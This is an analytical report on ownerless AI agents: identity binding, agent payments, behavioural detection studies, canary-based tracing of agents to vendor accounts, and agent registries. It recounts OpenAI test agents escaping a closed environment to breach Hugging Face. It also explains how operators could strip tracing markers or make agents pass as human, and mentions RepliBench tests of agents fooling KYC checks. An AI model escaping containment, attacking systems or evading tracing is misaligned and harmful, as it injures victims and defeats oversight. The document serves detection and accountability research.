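| Kept | Inkbox | The person whose email address the agent gives | Texts only to people who have opted in |
| Kept | WorkOS, registration with a user | A user who signs in and reads back a code | Permissions that the company grants |
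| Moved | Cloudflare account through Stripe | Stripe | $100 a month with each provider by default |
| Moved | Coinbase's Agentic Wallet | Whoever controls the email address | Spending caps and sanctions screening |
| Moved | Moltbook | The holder of an X account | The owner answers for the agent's actions |
| Dropped | AgentMail, with no person named | Nobody | The agent can't send email |
| Dropped | Cloudflare temporary account | Nobody | Deletion after 60 minutes if unclaimed |
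| Dropped | WorkOS, anonymous registration | Nobody | Restricted permissions |
| Dropped | x402 payment | Nobody | The money in the wallet |

The services that drop identity binding give the agent little, except for x402. A cloud account that lasts an hour can't host anything for long. x402 has no comparable restriction, because a payment from an anonymous wallet is worth as much to the seller as any other payment.

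### Should payments require an identity?

*A402* (2026), which proposes a faster successor to x402, argues that ordinary finance relies on KYC and so assumes each party has a legal identity. Agents may lack one, and they may need to make tiny payments to companies they have never dealt with. When Coinbase launched its agent wallets in February 2026, it said agents were "stuck waiting for human approval" whenever they needed money, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

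This is a good argument against asking a person to approve every one-cent payment, but it doesn't show that nobody should know who owns the wallet. A wallet provider could check an agent's user once, as a bank does, and then let the agent pay without further checks.

*Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) points out that the legal duties on payments still apply when the technology changes. It proposes adding code to the blockchain that checks each transfer against the rules and holds it until any missing requirement is met. This could keep payments quick for users who have already passed the checks, but the code would affect only transfers that go through it.

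It is also unclear how many agents pay this way. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* calls the service "proven at scale" because it has processed more than 100 million transactions. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. They traced where the wallets' money came from and where the sellers' takings went. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% were between linked wallets. Some of these may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence that agents are buying from independent sellers.

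The researchers could confirm only about $188,000 in payments to services they could name. The true amount of independent trade could be as high as $20.3 million, because they couldn't identify many of the recipients. Payment counts are easy to inflate because facilitators cover the blockchain fees, which came to about a quarter of a cent per payment.

The ledger doesn't record who controls a wallet. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way. An investigator with only the ledger therefore couldn't tell whether a person, a customer's agent or an ownerless agent made the payment.

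## Can behaviour reveal an agent that does not declare itself?

Websites can often recognise an undeclared agent from its browser setup and how it types, scrolls and moves the pointer. In laboratory tests, researchers have told agents from people with almost perfect accuracy, and usually identified the product too. But a shop that recognises a visitor as Perplexity's Comet still doesn't know whether a customer sent it. An ownerless agent running on the same software as customers' agents will look much like them.

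### What a browser and its user give away

A browser fingerprint combines details of the visitor's software and hardware that a script in the page can read, such as the browser's version, screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The combination may be rare even if each detail is common. When Fayolle and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, it always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a home computer. *FP-Agent* found the same two values.

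A website can collect some of the evidence before the page loads. To open an encrypted connection, a browser first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of the list depend on the software, and engineers call this pattern a TLS fingerprint, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It works best against agents that run in the cloud. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, most of these agents sent a list that no other tool shared, but agents on the researchers' own computers often sent the same list as the researchers' ordinary browsers.

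A behavioural fingerprint describes what a visitor does on a page. A script records how long each key is held down, the time between keystrokes, how far the page scrolls and the pointer's path. An agent in a customer's own copy of Chrome may have a normal browser fingerprint, but it still has to fill in forms, and may do so in a way no person would.

### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent*, a May 2026 study from the University of California, Davis, tested five commercial agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). The researchers built a website with three tasks: completing a long form to book a flight, searching a shop and filling a cart, and reading a forum thread and writing a long reply.

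Each agent made 1,000 attempts, split equally among the tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 records. The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each record. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The classifier labelled each record as one of the seven agents or as human.

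The researchers scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its identifications that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). An F1 of 1 means both are perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and 1.0000 with both.

Browser features did worse because agents on the same computer can have the same fingerprint. On the researchers' Mac, the fingerprints of Atlas, Claude and Browser Use were identical. The classifier labelled all three as Atlas because that was the most common label in its training data.

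Their behaviour was much easier to tell apart. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted whole passages of text, while Claude normally filled a field without pressing any keys. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern did press keys, but with average gaps of about 1 to 10 thousandths of a second. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly. Their pointers also travelled across the page, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Scrolling was less clear-cut, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further on average than the students did. (It had another giveaway: it sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but pasted with the Windows shortcut.)

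### Cloudflare caught one of the seven

The researchers then put their website behind Cloudflare's free bot controls, with the settings for blocking AI bots switched on. *FP-Agent*'s classifier had detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers of the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but those agents still finished their tasks.

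This is good evidence that a website can't rely on those free controls to keep agents out. It isn't a fair comparison of the two detectors, though, because only the classifier had been trained on hundreds of attempts by the same seven agents on the same pages. The researchers also didn't test Cloudflare's paid service.

The classifier's scores also depend on favourable conditions. Its only labels are the seven agent names and "human", so it cannot label an eighth agent as new. It also does worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on shopping and the forum and then tested it on flight booking, the score for behaviour alone fell from 0.9994 to 0.63. Adding browser features raised it to 0.97.

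That recovery is less reassuring because, in the test on new tasks, the classifier may have been helped by recognising laptops it had seen in training. The local agents ran on the researchers' own three machines, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents' browser fingerprints largely reflect those machines. In a real shop, the same agents would run on thousands of different laptops, many of which human shoppers also use.

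The human sample is small too. A fifth of 546 records is about 109, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on 109 records could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. On a website with a million human visits a month, even a 1% error rate would label 10,000 of them as agents. All the people in the study were students at one university. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager, or who uses the keyboard instead of a mouse because of a disability, might look more like an agent than those students did.

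With behaviour alone, the classifier's scores kept improving for about three minutes, and most of the agents finished a task within that time. With browser features added, the classifier needed about a minute. That could be soon enough for a shop to stop an order at checkout, but a short sign-up form might already be complete.

### A second study, with people on one laptop

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added evidence from the network in *Whose Agent Are You?*, first published in June. They tested six agents: Browser Use, Skyvern, Microsoft's AutoGen, and the browsing agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent visited seven test pages in a fixed order, 30 times. They compared the agents with 30 people and three traditional crawlers, which also made 30 visits each.

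The researchers measured the timing and headers of requests, the TLS connection, and behaviour on the page. They trained their classifier on 29 runs of each agent and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had been tested.

The paper's summary gives 100% accuracy for the four layers combined, but the results show 97.1%. Timing alone did better, identifying every visitor correctly when the classifier could see the whole visit. Accuracy was 87.6% with behaviour alone, 82.0% with headers and 74.7% with the TLS connection.

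Anthropic's and Google's agents show why several kinds of evidence are useful. Their TLS connections looked so alike that the classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from them. But Google's agent typed more than any other, and the classifier usually recognised it by its behaviour (F1 of 0.97).

Timing, however, worked far less well in a more realistic test. A website that wants to stop an agent must decide before the visit ends, so Kang and colleagues repeated the test with only the first few requests. Timing was then almost useless, because a handful of requests is too few to establish a rhythm. With all the evidence combined, F1 passed 0.6 after three requests, which might justify a closer look at a visitor but is hardly enough to justify refusing access.

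To protect their privacy, the human volunteers used the researchers' own laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop's connection and headers rather than people in general. The behavioural result doesn't have this weakness, and its F1 for humans was still a high 0.98.

The table compares the F1 scores from these two studies with those from Fayolle and colleagues, who trained and tested their own classifier on 1,370 visits. The studies used different agents and pages, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

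| Evidence | *FP-Agent* | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Not tested | Not tested | 0.54 |
| TLS connection | Not tested | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Request headers | Not tested separately | 0.80 | Counted with the browser |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested | 0.93 |
| Timing of requests, whole visit | Not tested | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.9994 | 0.88 | Not tested |
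| Everything combined | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The three groups reached similar scores using different methods, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the agents of early 2026 were recognisable in a laboratory. None of the three tested Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, which launched in September.

### How long will the differences last?

Most of these differences are by-products of how engineers built the agents. Anthropic, for example, presumably didn't intend Claude to fill in forms in a recognisable way. A routine update can therefore remove a difference that a website relies on, or add a new one. Several of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues studied changed noticeably within four months.

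Skyvern may already be an example. In *FP-Agent*, its pointer jumped straight to each target, as the other agents' pointers did. Kang and colleagues found that Skyvern moved the pointer more than any other agent they tested, and called its behaviour human-like. The two groups used different test pages and perhaps different versions of Skyvern, so it isn't clear why their results differ. But a shop that relied on pointer jumps to detect agents would have missed Skyvern in Kang and colleagues' study.

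Some developers also try to make their agents look human. This is difficult because the details of the disguise have to be consistent with one another. Fayolle and colleagues found that modes advertised as hiding automation often made an agent easier to detect. However, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that published detectors accepted an agent built to look human, although the timing between its actions remained a usable signal.

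According to Help Net Security, Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI expects evidence such as location and IP address to become worthless first, within six months. He has more confidence in how a visitor clicks, types and scrolls. His company sells detection, but the studies broadly support his ranking.

Websites can respond by retraining their classifiers. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 language models that browsed Amazon and Wikipedia using the same browser-control software. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each model from its actions. On one set of shopping tasks, the classifier scored 0.92. Its score fell to 0.44 when they changed the agents' instructions, then rose to 0.96 after they retrained it on examples of the new behaviour.

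However, retraining needs correctly labelled examples. A detection company can collect them for a popular product by subscribing to it and running it a thousand times, but it can't do that for an ownerless agent it has never knowingly encountered.

A classifier trained without examples of a model can only detect that the model's visits differ from those in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data. They measured how often a visit by the omitted model looked less familiar to the classifier than a visit by a known one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was above 60% for most models, and the highest was 84%. But one model scored 38% on a set of shopping tasks, so its visits usually looked more familiar than those of the models used in training.

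Simple agents will probably stay recognisable for some time, because their operators have little reason to imitate people. Customers want a booking made quickly, and human typing is slow. An agent that needs to avoid notice can accept the delay. Behavioural tests may therefore mostly catch agents that aren't trying to hide, including many that work for real customers.

### Which product, or whose agent?

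All these studies identify software. Despite their paper's title, Kang and colleagues can tell that an agent is Skyvern but not who is running it. Lugoloobi and colleagues go further and identify the language model, but thousands of unrelated people use the same model.

The studies couldn't have tested whether a classifier can tell authorised agents from unauthorised ones, because every agent in them was following a researcher's instructions. A classifier learns from labelled examples of each group, and the studies included no agents acting without anyone's permission.

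Suppose two copies of Browser Use, with the same model and the same version, log in to a shop. One is buying printer ink for a customer. The other has kept running after its operator lost control of it, and is buying a gift card with payment details still in its memory. Both type at the same speed and jump to the same buttons, so the shop can correctly identify both as Browser Use but has no reason to treat them differently.

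If the ownerless agent ran on unusual software, the shop might notice that it was unfamiliar, but that wouldn't distinguish it from a hobbyist's home-made agent or a new product in its first week. When Muse launched, for example, every detector that hadn't yet encountered it would have had to treat it as unknown.

An agent's goal might reveal more than how it moves. Ahmed suggests looking for groups of sessions that behave alike and pursue the same goal, which could indicate a coordinated swarm. This would help against a thief who sends 500 agents to try stolen passwords, but it wouldn't reveal a single ownerless agent that pays for its server each month. Legitimate customers also pursue the same goal at the same time, for example when concert tickets go on sale.

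To find agents that employees have connected to company accounts, Ahmed starts instead with the company's records of which outside programs each employee has allowed into a mailbox or calendar. An agent's speed is useful for noticing it, since no person reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3 a.m., but only the records show that somebody gave it permission and who that was.

Identifying the software can also harm customers. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile website could identify the visiting model and show it a malicious page designed to exploit that model's weaknesses. A shop could also refuse a competitor's agent while admitting others. The customer may never find out in either case, because the page measures the agent's behaviour without any visible sign.

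### Fifty ownerless agents among fifty thousand

Suppose, generously, that someone did find a behavioural difference between ownerless agents and the rest. A shop receives 50,000 agent sessions a month, of which 50 are ownerless. Its new test catches 95% of the ownerless ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how common ownerless agents are, but they show what happens when a test looks for something rare:

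- The test flags 95% of the 50 ownerless sessions, or about 48.
- It also flags 1% of the other 49,950 sessions, or about 500.
- The shop therefore has about 548 flags, of which 48 are right. That is roughly one in eleven.

The false flags outnumber the correct ones because 1% of a very large group is a larger number than 95% of a very small one. If the shop cancelled every flagged order, it would turn away about ten customers' agents for every ownerless agent it stopped.

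The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the laboratory scores. On 1,000 ownerless sessions and 1,000 others, this test would make 950 correct flags and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.97. On the shop's real traffic, the same test would have an F1 of 0.16 because ownerless sessions are so rare there. *FP-Agent* had 1,000 records of each agent and Kang and colleagues had 30, so their scores come from mixtures that no website receives.

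For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 legitimate sessions. To show that a test is that accurate, researchers would need many thousands of sessions known to be legitimate, far more than any of these studies collected from people.

A second test could help, especially if it measured something other than behaviour, such as whether a person had given permission. Two behavioural tests would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a customer's agent that moves oddly enough to fail one is likely to fail the other. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 45 ownerless sessions and 5 legitimate ones would fail both, so nine in ten flags would be correct.

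The harm from false flags also depends on what the shop does next. Asking the 500 customers to confirm their orders on their phones would take each of them a few seconds, but closing their accounts would shut out all 500, many of whom will have done nothing unusual except use an agent.

### When the shop could refuse them all

A shop that wants no agents has a much easier job, because it doesn't need to know who sent them. Suppose it receives the same 50,000 agent sessions, and its detector recognises 95% of agents of every kind. It refuses 47,500 sessions, including about 48 of the 50 ownerless ones, and all of those refusals are correct under its own rule. Its only false flags are people whom the detector mistakes for software.

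If the shop then decides to allow customers' agents, the detector still flags the same 47,500 sessions, but the shop now wants to stop only about one in a thousand of them.

Banks that ban outside agents still have an easier task. JPMorgan, for example, could use a classifier like *FP-Agent*'s as it stands. The classifier would stop any agent, with or without an owner, unless the agent passed for a person. The drawback is that customers who want to use an agent can't.

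A shop could also admit agents that declare themselves and use behaviour to find the ones that don't. *FP-Agent* recommends behavioural detection partly for this purpose, because signing is voluntary. The detector would again only have to distinguish software from humans among undeclared visitors. But the shop would turn away customers who use undeclared agents such as Muse.

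## Can a harmful agent be traced to its owner afterwards?

Investigators have a good chance of tracing a harmful agent if it uses a language model on a company's servers, because the company's logs link each request to an account. They still have to find the right entry among everybody else's. If the agent runs its own copy of a model, there are no such logs, and if it uses a stolen account, the logs lead to the victim of the theft.

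### Two investigations of one attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also gone to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face says in Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* that it couldn't tell whether the agents used a hosted model or one that the attacker had downloaded.

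The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and the agents had escaped. OpenAI's technical report describes how it discovered this. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on its own systems, but nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.

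On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. The victim sees what an agent does but not which account is behind it, while the company that runs the agent's model has logs of the account but doesn't see the harm. In this case, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

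Hugging Face was fairly lucky, because its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. It also helped that OpenAI both operated the agents and ran their model, so it had its own reasons to investigate. If a stranger had rented the model from OpenAI, the company might have noticed nothing wrong on its own systems.

### Putting a marker where the agent will read it

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the victim's evidence with the model vendor's logs. An agent passes much of what it reads to its model, so if somebody shows the agent a distinctive piece of text, which they call a canary, that text should appear in the logs next to an account.

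Suppose an agent keeps sending abusive messages to a shop's support desk. The tracing would go like this:

1. The shop reports the messages to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised party has the shop reply with an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent reads the reply and passes it to its model.
3. The authorised party notes the time and asks each participating vendor to search for the code in its logs from just before and just after.
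4. The vendor that finds the code looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the customer's details to the authorised party for a legal investigation.

The operator doesn't have to register anything in advance, and the authorised party doesn't see other customers' sessions.

If an agent is one of those that don't accept messages, the authorised party has to predict where it will go next, such as the next page of a catalogue it is copying. The party then plants the code there with an alarm that records when the agent opens the page. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate an innocent customer either.

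Existing text also works if the agent read a long enough passage of it and nobody else's session contained that passage at the time. Hugging Face might therefore have been able to send vendors the name of a private file that the agents had opened, without waiting for the agents to return. This could have identified OpenAI sooner, if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

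### Exact text and meaning

A code is easy to find, but an operator who wants to avoid detection can easily remove it by having another program rewrite everything before the agent's model receives it. An honest operator's software can also lose a code, for example when it summarises a web page or transcribes a phone call incorrectly.

Chocron and colleagues therefore use meaning instead of exact text against hostile operators. They start with a long list of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech in a conversation, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The authorised party picks a few properties at random, keeps the choice secret, and works them into what the agent will read. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions with that combination. Many sessions contain an angry caller, but few contain all the chosen properties within the same few minutes.

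The authorised party plants k properties, and the vendor declares a match when it finds at least m of them in a session. If k is 5 and m is 3, any session with at least three of the five properties matches. Raising m reduces false matches but makes the vendor miss more of the sessions it is looking for.

An operator may know the full list of properties without knowing which ones the authorised party chose. To avoid a match, it must remove at least k − m + 1 of the chosen properties, which is three in this example. Suppose the list has 30 properties and the operator removes 10 of them from everything its agent reads. Of the 142,506 ways to choose five properties from 30, 27,252 include at least three of those 10, so the operator avoids a match 19% of the time. If it removes 15 properties, it avoids a match half the time. It would have to remove 28 to be certain of avoiding one.

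Removing that much should also make the agent worse at its job, because the authorised party tries to use properties that the agent needs to understand. For example, if the operator's software hides a customer's anger from an agent that is trying to manipulate her, the agent may say the wrong thing.

### How often does the search find the right session?

Chocron and colleagues tested chat agents, agents that copy web pages, and an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. When the codes were exact and the operator wasn't trying to hide, the search found every code they had placed in conversations and hacking exercises. On web pages, the main risk was losing the code before it reached the model. When a language model condensed the pages first, each of the eight most durable visible codes remained more than 60% of the time.

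The next table gives their results for meaning. They planted five properties each time. In general rewriting, the operator paraphrased everything. In targeted rewriting, it knew the list of properties and changed every one it found.

| Agent | Properties needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
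| Web copying | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The claim in the paper's summary that the protocol "withstands adaptive transformations" is too strong for chat agents, since targeted rewriting hid about four in five of them. Planting nine properties instead of five raised the share of agents found after such rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. This would be a nuisance for a scammer who needs a victim's bank details, but probably wouldn't matter to a harasser.

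An operator could instead make its agent ignore any session that contains enough of the listed properties to match. This works, but ordinary conversations contain many of the same properties. At one strict setting, the agent would have to ignore 84% of unmarked conversations, so a scam agent would lose most of its potential victims.

As with behavioural tests, false matches outnumber true ones when the target is rare. If 10,000 chat sessions are active during the search and one belongs to the harasser, a false-match rate of 1.5% means about 150 innocent sessions will also match. If the authorised party plants nine properties and requires six to match, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent sessions, but the search finds the harasser only 79% of the time. A vendor shouldn't suspend anyone on this evidence alone. Chocron and colleagues intend the search to produce a ranked list for people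 to review.

Planting a second random selection in a later message would cut the 150 to about 2 if the two searches' errors were independent. An exact code avoids most of this problem because hardly any other user's session will contain RMA-7T4Q19 by chance.

The tests were also easier than real investigations in some ways. A language model wrote the conversations, and no vendor searched its customers' logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to use. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions.

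Searching for an exact code takes little computing time. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, up to 13,000 in the largest test. It roughly halved when the researchers searched the logs as sequences of numbered word fragments, the form in which models store text. A large vendor may have millions of sessions to search, but it can divide them among many machines.

Searching sessions by meaning takes more work because a classifier has to assess every session. Vendors already run similar classifiers to catch misuse. They would also have to store the classifier's inputs, but only briefly under the protocol, so an authorised party that waited too long might have nothing left to search.

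### Where the trail ends

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the agent's model, even if that model is freely available. It doesn't work if the operator runs the model itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, and use it without the developer's oversight. In November 2025 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An operator who runs one of these models to avoid tracing therefore doesn't lose much capability.

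Investigators cannot use the protocol to trace an ownerless agent that runs such a model on its own hardware. They could still look for other records, such as a hosted browser provider's logs or a cardholder's name, but no model vendor could help them.

If the agent uses a hosted model through a stolen account, the search leads to the person whose account was stolen. She may have to convince the police that she had nothing to do with the attack. But the search would still be useful, because the vendor can close the account and cut the agent off from its model until it finds another account.

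Tracing works better when an operator has lost control of an agent that still uses her account. It leads to the right person, who may not know the agent is still running but can explain what she built and help shut it down. Tracing can therefore help stop an agent even when nobody accepts responsibility for it.

### Identifying the owner in advance

The alternative is identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company before anything goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the number plates and registries that link cars to drivers. The police can use a plate to look up a car's owner, though a passer-by can't.

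Chan and colleagues survey ways to trace an agent to its owner but don't build a system. In one, a trusted intermediary holds the owner's identity and releases it only when necessary, as an internet provider can in a criminal investigation. A shop might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. The paper leaves open who could ask the intermediary for the name and on what grounds.

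Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype meant to verify both who is operating an agent and which program it is running. The agent stores its owner's biometric data and uses them to check whoever tries to operate it. The owner also passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain. She can show that she passed without giving her name by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The agent uses a similar proof to show other agents that it is running the program she registered, so the check would fail if a thief had substituted a different one.

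Like KYAPay's identity check, the biometric check can't show that the owner still directs the agent. An agent that had escaped the owner's control could keep running the registered program and pass the check. If the program relies on a hosted model, the proof presumably doesn't cover the instructions the program gets from that model.

### China's split between two agencies

China has built a national system that divides knowledge of an agent's owner between two government bodies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it from the inside, since some of them work for agencies that take part. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper reports no results from actual use. A person registers an agent in four steps:

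1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, which sends her to the Ministry of Public Security for an identity check that includes her face.
2. The Ministry tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her. The Center doesn't learn her name, and the Ministry doesn't learn about her agent.
3. She registers the agent's public key with the Center. The Center issues a credential which says that a verified person stands behind the agent.
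4. When the agent contacts a service that requires proof, it makes a fresh one from the credential. The service keeps a record of it.

If the agent cheats a shop, the shop can't look up the owner and has to persuade a legal authority to trace her. The authority makes the Center hand over the reference number, then makes the Ministry match the number to a name. Neither agency ever has both pieces of information. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives the agent an address similar to an email address but has no information linking the agent to its owner.

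| Design | What a website learns | Who can find the owner's name | Who can revoke | An agent that never registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | As little as the fact that a real person is responsible | The intermediary and whoever it may tell | Not decided | Websites may refuse it |
| Binding Agent ID | The agent's public blockchain entry and a proof of its program | Presumably the institution that checked the owner | Presumably the owner or that institution | It has no proof to show, so others may refuse it |
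| China's system | That a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent | A legal authority that obtains both pieces | Presumably the State Information Center, which issues the credential | The system doesn't prohibit it, but services may refuse it |

Revoking an agent's credential takes effect only when a service checks it. In China's system, a revoked agent can still use services that don't require proof.

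Registration is voluntary in China's system, and Chan and colleagues don't assume that it would be compulsory either. A person who plans to use an agent for fraud has a reason not to register it. If few websites require proof of registration, the register will mostly list owners of harmless agents. Even if many websites require it, they still have to recognise unregistered agents that pose as human visitors.

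An ownerless agent couldn't pass the Ministry's face check. But if its operator had registered it before losing control, it would still have its credential, and a trace would lead to the operator. Someone could also lend the agent a credential for a fee, as happens with payment cards. He et al. expect a black market in such registrations, because every real-name system has produced one. They concede that checking each person only once, rather than for every new agent, makes the problem worse.

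### The privacy objection

Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. An employee who uses an agent to send documents to a journalist has good reason to fear a register of agents' owners, even if nobody has misused it yet, because it could still be misused or leaked.

He and colleagues answer that accountability doesn't require websites to know who their visitors are. In their system, an agent's credential doesn't give its owner's name to the businesses the agent visits, so they can't sell or leak it. This is a good answer to people who mainly fear companies, but it has a gap because the agent keeps the same identifier everywhere. A shop that delivers shoes to the owner will have her name anyway, and it could compare records with other services to find out what else her agent has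 done.

They largely admit that their answer to people who fear the state is weaker. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. Only law and policy restrain improper requests, because neither agency has a technical control to block them. The system doesn't tell the owner that an authority has identified her. Each agency may keep a log of its part, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check the whole trace.

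The separation may also be weaker than it appears. China's police belong to the Ministry of Public Security, and He and colleagues include law enforcement among the authorities that may trace an agent. In a police investigation, only the State Information Center's piece would have to come from outside the ministry.

The split still has some value. A thief who broke into one agency would get only half of what he needed, and an official who wanted to identify someone improperly would have to involve both agencies, each of which might keep a record. He and colleagues acknowledge that a cryptographic scheme requiring several independent bodies to cooperate would protect better against abuse. But they object that such a scheme is difficult to run on a national scale, and that the state would probably appoint those bodies too.

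They also argue that an agent nobody can ever trace gives its operator immunity, though they limit this claim to actions with legal consequences. They point out that governments have already eliminated anonymous bank accounts. The argument is persuasive for agents that borrow money or sign contracts, but much less so for agents that only read public pages or post opinions.

By the paper's own standard, a state shouldn't hold these identities if its courts can't restrain the authorities that use them. The paper doesn't assess whether China's courts can do so, calling this a legal question outside its scope. It is probably the most important question for a Chinese user deciding whether to register.

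The vendor search in *Who Owns This Agent?* needs no new register, because vendors already have accounts and logs. But a government could misuse the search by planting a code on its own website, waiting for a journalist's agent to read the page, and asking vendors whose agent it was. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and keep records for auditors. Vendors would then have to judge whether a government's reason was legitimate, and some might be reluctant to refuse a request.

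The search also affects customers who have nothing to do with the case. Even at the strict chat setting, a search of 10,000 sessions would flag about 20 of them, and the vendor's staff might have to read their conversations to rule them out.

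## Does an agent-friendly web make it materially easier for an ownerless agent to operate?

An agent-friendly web probably makes only a small difference to a single ownerless agent so far. Some services have become easier to join, and the agent can buy more with a cryptocurrency wallet than before. But it still has to earn money, and shops that let in customers' agents don't help it do that. The difference could be much larger if there were thousands of ownerless agents, because companies would struggle to remove them without also cutting off real customers.

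### What the agent would need

A delegated agent uses its user's accounts, money and computer, while an ownerless agent has to get its own. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study agents that could pay for their own operation. They set a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

To operate without an owner, an agent needs a source of income, a way to hold and spend money, computing power, an email address and perhaps a phone number.

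Software no longer has to pass a bot test to get a mailbox from AgentMail, though AgentMail still limits what an agent can do without a person. The test may not have been much of a barrier anyway, since agents can solve many CAPTCHAs.

Income is much harder to get. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design. Qu and colleagues report that even leading agents such as Manus succeeded on only about 2.5% of them. The result dates from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The $200 is its builder's own claim on LinkedIn, and he presumably supplied the accounts that received the money. The model developer MiniMax reports that an agent can cost as little as $1 an hour to run. At that price, running the blogging agent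 continuously for a week would have cost $168, leaving $32 for its server and everything else.

An agent-friendly web does little to help an ownerless agent earn money. Shops and airlines admit agents as customers, which only lets them spend it. To earn money, an agent has to find somebody who will hire it or buy from it, and most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue had earned almost nothing.

An agent can easily hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, and could create one before any shop admitted agents. Sellers now offer more that the wallet can pay for, including hosted browsers and access to language models. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), warns against concluding that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without a person's approval, but whoever administers the agent's server can still switch the agent off.

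Getting a bank account or card requires a know-your-customer (KYC) identity check. *RepliBench*, an April 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), included a simple version of this check, which models had to fool with a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. They failed completely, but AISI expected better image generators to change this.

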